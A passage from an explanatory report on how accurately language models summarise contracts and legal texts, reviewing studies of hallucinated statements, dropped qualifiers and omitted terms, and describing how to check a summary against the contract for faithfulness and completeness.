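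Netflix's clause makes payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". The simplified version dropped that qualifier and stated that Netflix couldn't refund payments. Where the law requires a refund in some circumstances, a customer who believed the summary might never ask for one. The simplified version had only 16% fewer words than the original.

The Amazon sentence is a subtler case because it is correct but omits a risk to the buyer. In GPT-4's version, physical items "are yours once we give them to the carrier for delivery", which most shoppers would read as good news, or at least as harmless. Under the original clause, however, the buyer also bears the loss if the parcel disappears after that point. A lawyer might infer this from the transfer of ownership, but the summary isn't for lawyers. Arbel and Becher made the same criticism of the simplified clauses on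 returns.

GPT-4's version of Spotify's clause was slightly longer than the original and replaced specific legal terms with simpler ones that don't mean the same thing. The original was already confusing. It first makes uninstalling the service the user's only remedy, then caps damages at the larger of $30 and whatever the user paid in the previous 12 months, which means $30 for someone on the free version.

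The professors also tested ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude on Spotify's terms as a whole, in which they had identified 11 "traps", terms that could catch out an unwary consumer. Both models captured most of the traps, but each omitted some. The pattern of omissions suggested that two models could fill each other's gaps, but also that language models might systematically miss certain kinds of information, which a second model wouldn't fix. The study attributes some of the flaws to chunking and treats them as temporary, which seems fair because newer models can take in far longer texts.

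These results don't establish an error rate. The professors chose the clauses because they matter to consumers, assessed the quality themselves, and used models that are now more than three years old. The test does show that readability scores don't protect against distortion. "We can't refund you" scores better than the accurate version because it lacks the qualifier. The error closest to an invention was a suggested requirement for active consent that wasn't in the original. Nearly all the other faults were distortions or omissions. Arbel and Becher still considered the tools useful for everyday deals in which nobody would hire a lawyer.

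### How often summaries contain unsupported statements

To measure an error rate properly, someone has to check every statement in a large number of summaries, and very few studies of legal text have done so. Deroy and colleagues ran partial, automatic checks on summaries of their 100 judgments. They measured the share of numbers in each summary that also appear in the judgment, and did the same for the names of people, places and organisations. The table shows the average share that didn't match, calculated from their averages for matches.

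| Model (2023 test) | Numbers not in the judgment | Names not in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, given a target length | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| Text-davinci-003, given a target length | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Legal-LED | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Legal-LED, after training on Indian judgments | 2.3% | 17.2% |

These figures may be too high or too low. The software that finds names has trouble with Indian legal documents, so some of the mismatches may be false alarms. But this kind of check, while it can detect some invented details, misses most distortions. It would pass GPT-3.5 Turbo's statement that the four lawyers were guilty of contempt, because their names appear in the judgment. It would also pass "$120,000 a year".

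More recent studies mainly test answers to questions about documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers (30%) about a supplied set of documents contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT (6 of 15) and for Gemini (4 of 10), but 13% for Google's NotebookLM (2 of 15), which attaches citations to its answers. With so few answers, one more error would raise a tool's rate by 7 to 10 points, so the gap is at most weak evidence that NotebookLM hallucinates less than the others.

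*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) is closer to legal work. It tests eight systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The questions covered two bodies of legal text, one of them the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Systems built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, could hallucinate in nearly half their answers. A system that combined GPT-5 with a keyword search was the most reliable. Most hallucinations were single unsupported claims in otherwise sound answers.

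That last finding matters because readers who judge a summary by its general quality may trust the one statement that is wrong. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found that ChatGPT's faulty answers contained 1.5 hallucinations on average, which fits a pattern of isolated errors, but Gemini's contained four.

These rates depend heavily on whether one counts false statements or summaries that contain them. If a summary contains 20 statements, and each independently has a 2% chance of being false, about a third of such summaries will contain at least one false statement. A vendor could still truthfully advertise "98% accurate". *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading legal research tools produced hallucinated content more than 17% of the time, but those tools were answering research questions, so the figure isn't a rate for summaries.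 The paper treats hallucinations as inherent, and so concentrates on helping people find them.

The best-known test of commercial legal products on summarisation is the Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025. Vals AI compared four tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, including document summarisation. The tools were CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters), Vincent AI (vLex), Harvey Assistant and Oliver (Vecflow). According to an account published by Xira, CoCounsel had the top score for summarisation, 77.2%.

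CoCounsel's score measures performance against criteria that the testers set in advance for each task. A summary can lose marks for omissions as well as errors, so the score does not show that 22.8% of CoCounsel's statements were false. The field was also partly self-selected, because vendors could choose which tasks to enter. LawNext's *legal ai tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from everything except legal research after the report had been written.

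There is still no good published figure for how often the models on sale in late 2026 make false statements when they summarise contracts. The gap between Llama 3 8B and GPT-5 suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that rates from 2023 are probably too high for the best systems, though perhaps not for a cheap model built into a signing app.

### When readers disagree about what the text supports

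All these rates depend on a grader being able to tell whether the source document supports a statement. Whether a contract supports a statement is often debatable, as a recent study of non-disclosure agreements shows.

ContractNLI, a dataset from 2021, contains 607 real non-disclosure agreements and short statements about them. Each statement is labeled as entailed by the contract, contradicted by it, or neutral. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Many automatic checks of summaries use the same task, with the contract as the premise and a sentence of the summary as the hypothesis.

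In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of the dataset using strict logic. They counted a contract P as entailing a statement H only if P and not-H can't both be true, and as contradicting H only if P and H can't both be true. They labelled all other statements neutral, including those that follow only with an assumption that the contract doesn't contain.

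The stricter test changed 109 labels. Of these, 71 went from entailed to neutral and only 14 moved the other way. The paper describes 400 relabelled examples but its totals add up to 500, so the changes affect between 22% and 27% of the set. According to the researchers, many of the inferences that failed the strict test were legally sound readings of a contract, even though they did not follow logically.

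In one of their examples, an agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Under strict logic, this doesn't support the statement that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information, because the clause never establishes that speech is a form of disclosure. Yet hardly any businessperson would object to a summary that included the statement.

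In the other example, the clause lets the recipient use the information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement limits use to purposes stated in the agreement. Despite their similar wording, the two differ if the parties described the purpose in an email and never put it in the agreement. The clause would then permit use for that purpose, but the statement would not. The original label treated the statement as following from the clause. A strict reading reveals the difference, which could matter in a dispute.

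People also found these judgments difficult. Two annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels (kappa 0.627), and a logician settled the rest. The annotators mostly disagreed about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and rarely about whether it was entailed or contradicted.

The researchers then gave five models the labelling guidelines and an expanded set of 610 examples. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time.

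| Model | Correct | Neutral, but the model found support | Supported, but the model chose neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 30.4% | 4.2% |

(The percentages are shares of all the examples, and the remaining errors involve contradictions.)

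Every model was more likely to accept a statement that the text didn't strictly support than to reject one that it did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, the ratio was about eight to one. When Claude instead translated the texts into formal logic and the researchers ran the result through Z3, a program that tests logical statements, the share of unsupported statements accepted fell to 3.9%. The same method made some other models too strict. With DeepSeek, it rejected supported statements in 21.5% of the examples.

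Although classifying statements differs from writing summaries, a model that accepts an unstated assumption when it reads a clause will probably also include that assumption in a summary. It will also tend to approve the assumption when it judges a summary it didn't write.

The grading rules behind a published error rate need to state which inferences the graders accepted. The writer of a summary can avoid the question of whether an inference is acceptable by flagging it. "You may use the data only for the purpose of disclosure, which the agreement doesn't define" is barely longer than a sentence based on a guess about what that purpose is.

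### Where errors fall in a long summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that the end of a summary is usually the least reliable part, so a reader who has time to check only part of one might start there. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, all small models from around 2024. The source texts were Wikipedia articles, research papers and government reports of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and included no contracts.

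The researchers had a language model break each summary sentence into single facts. A second model compared each fact with every sentence of the source and scored it from 0 to 1 according to the strongest support it found. A summary sentence's score is the average of its facts' scores. To measure the effect of position, the researchers cut each summary into five equal parts and subtracted the score of the last part from the average of the first four.

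When Llama 3.1 wrote long summaries of Wikipedia articles, the last of the summary's five parts scored lower than the rest at every source length, by 3.3 to 11.8 points out of 100. With sources of 8,000 tokens, the five parts scored 76, 70, 72, 69 and 61. Short summaries of 100 to 200 words also tended to get worse towards the end, but less severely. The length of the source made little difference compared with the length of the summary. Mistral was the exception, as its summaries were often weakest at the beginning.

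To test whether the end of any summary is less faithful because it covers minor points, which are easier to get wrong, the researchers looked at summaries of news articles written by people. The human summaries' faithfulness scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. The researchers then examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As the summary grew, attention shifted from the source to the summary's own earlier sentences in most of the models, but stayed fairly even in Mistral. This fits the idea that a model near the end of a long summary relies too much on what it has already written, though the evidence is a correlation across a few models.

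The scoring method may exaggerate the problem for some kinds of text. It compares each fact with one source sentence at a time, so a correct statement that combines two sentences can get a low score. In the software agreement, an accurate account of the liability cap has to combine the cap with section 14.3, so it might well score low. If models tend to put such combined statements near the end, the scoring method would account for part of the decline.

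The possibility still deserves attention because a summary that follows the order of the contract is likely to reach liability, termination and the schedules last. Those terms can cost the most money, and they would appear where the model is least reliable and the reader most tired. Moving them to the top of the summary has no downside.

Summarising the source in chunks and merging the results worked best against the decline. In one test, this cut Llama's drop at the end from 10.3 points to 2.0. For a contract, though, chunking again risks separating the cap from its exception, so a developer who uses it should at least keep clauses that refer to each other in the same chunk.

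## Missing terms and qualifiers

Suppose the buyer's agent corrects its summary of the software agreement to read: "The term is three years. The first-year fee is $120,000. Liability is capped at 12 months' Fees, with exceptions." Every sentence is now true, but the buyer still doesn't know that the fee rises each year, that the agreement renews, or whose liability is uncapped under the exceptions.

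Omissions mislead because readers assume that a summary covers whatever matters. If a summary of a three-year software agreement leaves out the renewal clause, a buyer will reasonably conclude that the agreement ends after three years. Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements. A suspicious reader can check a stated price of "$120,000 a year" against the contract, but to notice that a renewal clause is missing, the reader has to know already that software agreements often renew.

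In medicine, *OmitEHR* (2026) gives one indication of how common omissions are. Software flagged the ten likeliest omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed them. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, but they often disagreed about which omissions were meaningful. Of the 250 flagged items, at least one clinician confirmed 141 and both confirmed 71.

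### Why exceptions and rare clauses disappear first

A software agreement's liability clause might read, "The supplier's liability is limited to the Fees paid in the 12 months before the claim, except as stated in section 14.3." The exception is the easiest part to cut because what remains is still a complete sentence on the right topic. GPT-4 made the same kind of cut when it simplified Netflix's refund clause for Arbel and Becher.

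Cross-referenced limits are even more easily lost in a summary. To report this one properly, the writer has to find section 14.3, work out whose liability it uncaps, and explain it in perhaps 30 words. "With exceptions" is accurate and takes only two words, but it is nearly useless to the buyer.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) treats the omission of qualifiers as a separate type of summary error. Its instructions for writing test passages require at least four or five important claims that are heavily hedged, so that a careless summary would turn "may acquire" into "will acquire". The hedges include phrases such as "subject to regulatory approval", which are common throughout contracts.

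Models can also get rare clauses wrong because their training makes the usual term more probable than the unusual one. In the hidden-clause test of *Generative Gap Filling*, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were all right about 87 of the 119 contracts. All six were wrong about five others, where the clause reversed a market or legal default. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which follow standard templates, but 61% for indemnification provisions, which the parties tend to negotiate.

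These results suggest that different models make similar predictions about what a contract contains, although they aren't omission rates. A buyer who compares summaries from two models may find that they agree because both left out the same unusual clause.

### Twelve models on 100 court cases

The most detailed measurement of omissions in long legal summaries comes from court records. For the *Gavel* benchmark (January 2026), Dou and colleagues had 12 models summarise 100 US civil-rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. The cases are grouped by length into five sets of 20, at about 32,000, 64,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens per case. Cases in the shortest set are around 24,000 words long, and one case can contain dozens of documents.

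Each model's prompt defined the 26 items on the court-case checklist from *ExpertLongBench*. The grading was also similar to that benchmark's, with each item compared against an expert's summary, which takes one to four hours to write. An item with a single value, such as the filing date, got half credit if either the model's or the expert's version contained only part of the other.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

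F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart, so a summary can't get a high score by doing well on only one. The summary "The term is three years" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25% on the lawyer's four-item list for the software agreement. The ordinary average is 62.5%, but the F1 is 40%. The twelve-word summary, marked leniently, has an F1 of 57%.

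The best model in *Gavel*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 59.1%. (Calculating F1 from its average precision and recall gives 60.4%, so the researchers probably computed F1 for each case and then averaged.) The two checklists are too different to compare the scores directly, but the twelve-word summary shows how much a text with an F1 in the high fifties can leave out.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall, shortest cases | Recall, longest cases | Average words |
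|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 712 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 61.5 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 37.2 | 391 |
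| Qwen3 32B | 63.0 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 34.1 | 371 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.1 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 32.1 | 324 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.3 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 293 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 25.7 | 264 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 270 |

All the models did well on facts with a single value. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0 for three settlement items. The top five models each averaged below 0.2 on settlements, on related cases and on the monitoring of court orders.

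Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, which is too few for a precise score. These terms usually appear near the end of the record and are mentioned less often than details such as the parties' names. Unusual clauses in contract schedules similarly tend to appear late and be mentioned rarely. The models also did poorly at matching the expert's choice of facts outside the checklist, where the best score was 17.3 out of 100, by GPT-4.1. Dou and colleagues add on their project page that many models leave out the names of specific people and organisations. In a contract summary, this could leave the reader not knowing which company in a group is liable.

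Recall fell for every model between the shortest and the longest cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it dropped from 63.6% to 47.9%, while precision rose slightly, from 63.4% to 68.1%. The longest cases were too long for nine of the 12 models, so the researchers cut text from the end of each document, which explains part of those models' decline. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 could process the full text, and their recall still fell by 14 to 18 points.

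These three models may have written too little rather than lost track of long documents. The experts' summaries grew from 470 words for the shortest cases to 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew only from 405 to 560. A summary less than half as long as the expert's can't easily contain the same facts, however well the model processed the record. The groups also contain different cases, and the longer ones may be more complicated in ways unrelated to length.

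### Whether omission outweighs hallucination

Dou and colleagues conclude that current models are more likely to leave out key information than to invent it. Precision was roughly 10 points or more above recall for 10 of the 12 models. But the benchmark compares each summary only with the expert's summary, not with the court documents. If a model correctly reports a motion that the expert omitted, its precision score falls.

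The unconfirmed third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's content therefore includes true details, partial matches and real errors, in unknown proportions. This flaw helps the researchers' case, because it makes invention look more common than it was. Recall is also flawed, because a missing fact counts as an omission whenever one expert included it, even if it would make little difference to most readers.

The scoring is also imprecise. When several people extracted the checklist items from the same summaries, their lists matched each other at only 83.6 on the benchmark's scale, so 100 isn't a realistic target. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often Gemini 2.5 Pro included less or more than the expert on a typical item. One set is 76.5% for less and 26.5% for more, and the other is 70% and 59%, a much smaller difference.

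Omission was probably a bigger problem than hallucination for most of these models, but *Gavel* doesn't report the hallucination rate needed to confirm this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't fit the pattern because their recall was higher than their precision. They may have invented more details than the other models, or just included more true details that the experts left out.

### How far the results carry over to contracts

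The percentages in *Gavel* don't transfer to contracts. A court record describes events across many documents that repeat each other. A contract is a set of rules, and a single mention of an exception can change what they require. Most contracts are also much shorter. The longest one in the *ContractEval* test has 301,000 characters, or very roughly 75,000 tokens, which is below the middle length group in *Gavel*. The steep losses at 256,000 tokens and above mainly matter when summarising a master agreement together with years of amendments and order forms.

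The weakness on rare items is more likely to carry over to contract summaries, because tests on contracts show it too. These tests mostly ask a model to find or extract clauses, which is easier to score than a summary. The model also has to answer a question about each type of clause, so it can't leave one out without stating that the contract has no such clause.

*ContractEval* (August 2025) measured how often models make this claim wrongly. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.1% for GPT-4.1. Small open models did far worse, at 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. The paper's definition leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all the questions or only of those with a clause to find. Only about 30% of the questions had one, and the compressed Qwen3 found a fair number of them, so its 30.6% must be a share of the questions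 with a clause.

Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of false denials, at zero, apparently because it offered some text in answer to every question. Its F1 was only 0.19, so the answers were not very useful.

*ContractEval* also reports results by clause type for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B. Both scored near zero on uncapped liability, jointly owned intellectual property and the notice period for stopping a renewal. For the software buyer, uncapped liability is the most important thing to know about section 14.3, and the notice period is the most important thing to know about the fourth year. An answer counted as correct only if it covered every word that the annotators had marked, so the models may have found parts of these clauses without getting credit.

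*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tests newer models on 510 contracts and the same 41 types of clause. Judging by the paper's accuracy figures, about a third of the questions asked about a clause that the contract contained.

| Model | Clauses missed | Clauses reported where the annotators found none | Wrong answers that add a condition, minus those that drop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | −2.4 points |
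| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | +16.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | −20.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | −19.0 points |

Llama had the highest overall accuracy, 89%, even though it missed the most clauses, including more than half of the numeric ones. When two-thirds of the questions ask about a clause that isn't in the contract, a model that always answers "not present" will be right about two-thirds of the time. A vendor's accuracy figure for clause detection is therefore of little use without the share of clauses missed.

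The last column covers clauses that the model found but reported wrongly. Dropped conditions made up 23.7% of Qwen's wrong answers, or about 12% of all the clauses it found, compared with about 2.5% for GPT-5.2. These figures are probably underestimates, because most wrong answers were put in a separate category for scope errors, which could include lost limits such as "within 50 miles".

Gemini 2.5 Flash made all these judgments, and nobody checked a sample of them by hand. It was given the extracted answer and the annotators' answer, but not the contract. If GPT-5.2 quoted a real exception that the annotators hadn't marked, Gemini would have counted it as an invented condition. This flaw, which *Gavel*'s precision score shares, could explain some of GPT-5.2's apparent tendency to add conditions.

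The newest frontier models with published results on contracts had high recall. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on filling in a 26-field form for each of 24 contracts annotated by at least two lawyers. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 90.2% and a precision of 68.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 had 86.2% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 86.0% and 78.3%. All three therefore reported too much more often than they left something out, the opposite of the usual result in *Gavel*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies, and its recall was 55.3% on the court summaries and 89.8% on the contract forms.

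The contract test was easier in two ways. The researchers used only contracts in which a preliminary automated search had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, which excluded contracts whose terms are hard to find. For long clauses, an answer only had to overlap with the lawyers' text to count as correct, so a model could omit the exception to a liability cap and still get full credit. The researchers work for the software vendor Onit, and Onit's own model won by a small margin.

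Even so, every model was weak on price. The best F1 was 0.476 for a contract's annual value and 0.700 for its total value. Rigid matching rules for amounts explain some of this, but a price that rises each year, like the software buyer's, also has no single annual value to report. By contrast, five of the six models scored a perfect 1.0 on the notice period for renewal, the item on which GPT-4.1 mini had scored near zero. Models may have improved, but the scoring was different, and probably few of the 24 contracts had such a clause.

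Models also make mistakes when a contract really does lack a relevant clause. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) applied 58 scenarios to ten insurance contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 87.8% of them correctly, ChatGPT-5.3 72.9% and Gemini 3 65.2%. The most common error was to treat the missing clause as a reason to deny the claim, rather than as a gap that left the question open.

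### Choices that affect what a summary leaves out

A model can read the whole contract at once or work through it in sections. Dou and colleagues tested the second approach by splitting the case records into chunks of 16,000 tokens. A model read the chunks in order and updated a list of checklist values as it went. Recall was 28.2 points higher on average than in the top five models' summaries, up from roughly 47% to 75%. The gain was 36.6 points for settlements and 45.9 for related cases.

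This result can't be attributed to chunking alone, because the models in the chunking test also answered a separate question for each item, and their lists didn't have to be short or readable. The method also collected a lot of wrong or unwanted content, because an incorrect value from an early chunk tended to stay on the list. Its best overall score was 38.8, compared with 46.9 when GPT-4.1 read the whole record and answered one question per item.

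Those results point to a two-stage process, in which the model first lists the terms one at a time and then writes the summary from that list. Dou and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. For a contract that fits in the model's context window, the whole-document version looks safer because it keeps the liability cap and section 14.3 together.

Length limits are a more obvious cause of missing terms. A 100-word summary of the software agreement allows about 12 words for each of the eight items on the buyer's list, which is too few to state a liability cap and its exceptions. In *Gavel*, the three models that wrote the shortest summaries also had the lowest recall. But GPT-5 used nearly twice as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro and its recall was less than three points higher, so writing more isn't a complete solution. A sensible instruction is to keep every item on the list and use as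 many words as each item's conditions require.

Putting the checklist in the prompt is worthwhile but doesn't guarantee coverage. All the models in *Gavel* had the 26 definitions, but none included even 60% of what the experts did. The much higher recall in Lincoln and colleagues' test suggests that requiring a separate answer for each item helps. However, a model may then fill an empty field with something that doesn't belong there. It is also more honest to write "found no renewal clause" than "no renewal clause." If the second is false, it is worse than leaving the item out, because it gives the buyer a reason to stop looking.

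Asking a model to be accurate can make it more likely to broaden a text's conclusions, according to *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity, moved a past result into the present tense or turned a finding into a recommendation. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another added an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which had a broad conclusion themselves.

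| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the models, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this. Expert-written summaries of full medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles, so summarising doesn't have to broaden a conclusion.

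The study measured how far conclusions widened, not how many facts the summaries omitted. It is only loosely relevant to contracts, which are already written in the present tense and already contain instructions such as "the buyer must pay within 30 days". The closest equivalent is a lost limit, as in the Netflix clause. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Someone writing a prompt for contracts would do better to name what the summary must keep, such as every "except", "unless" and "subject to", though there doesn't seem to be a published test of that wording.

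Technical settings can matter as much as the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Developers can change the temperature, but users of ordinary chat apps generally can't. In *ContractEval*, Qwen3 8B wrongly answered that a clause was absent 24.8% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 11.0% with it. The larger Qwen3 14B also made this error less often with reasoning, but its F1 score fell from 0.473 to 0.387.

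Adding a debate step reduces omissions less than it reduces invented clauses. Yadav and Gurugubelli had Gemma 4 26B play several roles that challenged and defended each answer before a final ruling. On 120 contracts, this cut invented clauses from 524 to 287, but the share of real clauses the model missed fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%.

A newer model doesn't necessarily do better either. LegalOn reports that GPT-5.5 scored three percentage points below GPT-5.4 in its contract-review test because it raised more false alarms, and that turning on reasoning didn't make up the difference. The drop is small and comes from a vendor's own benchmark. Still, before switching models, a developer should test the new one on contracts whose unusual terms are already known.

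## Checking a summary against the contract

Whichever model writes the summary, someone should check it against the contract before the buyer signs. They have to check that the contract supports each statement in the summary, which tests faithfulness, and that the summary includes the contract's important terms, which tests completeness.

### From the summary to the contract

To check a summary for faithfulness, the checker splits it into single claims, finds the contract clause each claim is based on, and decides whether that clause supports the claim.

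Splitting a summary sentence into separate claims helps because part of the sentence can be right and part wrong. "Three years at $120,000 a year" contains a correct claim about the term and a wrong one about the price. But each claim has to keep its conditions. Suppose a checker splits "liability is capped at 12 months' Fees, except for data leaks" into "liability is capped" and "there is an exception for data leaks". The first claim is false on its own, and the second omits what the exception applies to.

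The checker often has to find more than one clause. The cap in the software agreement, for example, depends on the definition of "Fees" and on section 14.3, so the checker has to read all three together. Searching the contract for "notwithstanding" can also reveal another clause that overrides the cap.

To decide whether the clause supports the claim, the checker can ask whether the other side could comply with the contract and still make the claim false. The claim "$120,000 a year" fails because the supplier can charge $128,400 in the second year without breaking the agreement. "Liability capped at 12 months' fees" also fails, because section 14.3 removes the cap in some cases. "Three years" passes as a description of the initial term.

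The agent's corrected summary, which gives the three-year term, the first-year fee and a cap "with exceptions", passes on all three claims despite leaving out the renewal. Checking more carefully wouldn't help, because the checker looks up only the claims in the summary, so even an empty summary would pass. The checker might happen to notice the renewal if it is in the same clause as the term, but the procedure doesn't direct them to look for it.

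### From the contract to the summary

The checker should start the completeness check by listing the material terms before reading the summary. Someone who has just read about a term, a price and a cap may well look for only those three. The eight-item list for the software buyer is a good start, but finding unusual terms requires reading the whole contract, including the schedules. For each clause, the checker can ask whether it makes the buyer pay, restricts the buyer, takes away a right or sets a deadline.

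The checker then looks for each term in the summary. The corrected summary does badly:

| Item | What the summary includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and term | Three years | Partial: no software, users or dates |
| Price | $120,000 in the first year | Partial: no 7% rise and no three-year total |
| Renewal | Nothing | Missing |
| Early exit | Nothing | Missing |
| Service | Nothing | Missing |
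| Liability | A cap "with exceptions" | Partial: no meaning of "Fees" and no account of section 14.3 |
| Indemnities | Nothing | Missing |
| Data | Nothing | Missing |

A summary can contain only true statements and still cover none of the eight items in full. For each missing item, the checker goes back to the contract and either adds the term to the summary or records that the contract doesn't have one.

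This check also has a gap, because it covers only the items on the list. If the summary included a promise of free staff training and the contract never mentioned training, a checker working through the eight items could easily miss it, but the faithfulness check would catch it.

### What the scores hide

Suppose a longer summary makes 16 statements and the contract supports 15 of them. Its precision is 15/16, or 94%. The summary covers 13 of the 20 material terms on the checker's list, so its recall is 13/20, or 65%. Precision alone would not show that seven terms are missing.

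Longer summaries are also more likely to contain an error. If each statement has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, going from 20 statements to 40 lowers the chance that all of them are right from about two-thirds to 45% (0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times). Real errors probably aren't independent. A model that misreads the definition of "Fees" may get both the cap and the late-payment charge wrong. When errors cluster, more summaries are entirely correct, but the faulty ones contain more errors.

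Spot checks are a poor way to find omissions. If a contract has 60 clauses and the summary omits one that matters, someone who reads 10 clauses at random has a one in six chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, they would have to read 54. The odds are better for the summary with seven missing terms. If each is in its own clause, someone who reads 10 clauses has about a 74% chance of finding at least one. But on average they will find only 1.2 of the seven, so a spot check can show that a summary is poor but will usually miss most of the omissions.

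### Comparing words, then meanings

Doing both checks by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate them. The oldest methods, such as ROUGE, only count shared words. If the human-written summary is "The agreement renews for a fourth year unless the buyer cancels", changing "unless" to "if" reverses the meaning but keeps 10 of the 11 words. A correct paraphrase, "You will pay for another twelve months if you don't give notice", shares only the word "for".

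Entailment models compare meanings instead. They classify whether a passage entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither, using the same three labels as ContractNLI. Developers usually train them on short texts, and software that tests one paragraph at a time can reject a correct statement that combines two clauses from different paragraphs.

A large language model can do the same comparison with more context. *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries* (Tan, Grail and Quartey, 2024) tested this on UK Supreme Court cases, for which the Court publishes its own press summaries. The researchers, who work for Thomson Reuters, had models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o write five summaries of each of seven cases. They then broke all the summaries into points by hand and worked out how much of the press summary each model had covered.

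For the automatic version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the summaries into points. It then compared each point in the press summary with the five most similar points in the model's summary. For each pair, it gave a one-sentence explanation and a yes-or-no answer on whether the two points meant the same thing. The table shows how well this and other methods matched the human scores on the 20 summaries of the four test cases.

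| Method | Correlation with human scores | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.52 | 17 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.68 | 13 |
| BERTScore (words with similar meanings) | 0.59 | 33 |
| Short facts and an entailment model, trained on news | 0.64 | 9 |
| Longer points and an entailment model, retrained on legal text | 0.81 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about ten examples | 0.94 | 4 |

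A correlation of 0.94 is high, but it describes total scores, in which some errors cancel out. When Claude decided that two points matched, it was right only 60% of the time. A rule that let each point match only once removed many of these mistakes. After that, 87% of the points Claude marked as covered were in fact covered. About one in eight was still marked wrongly, which matters to a buyer if one of those points is the renewal.

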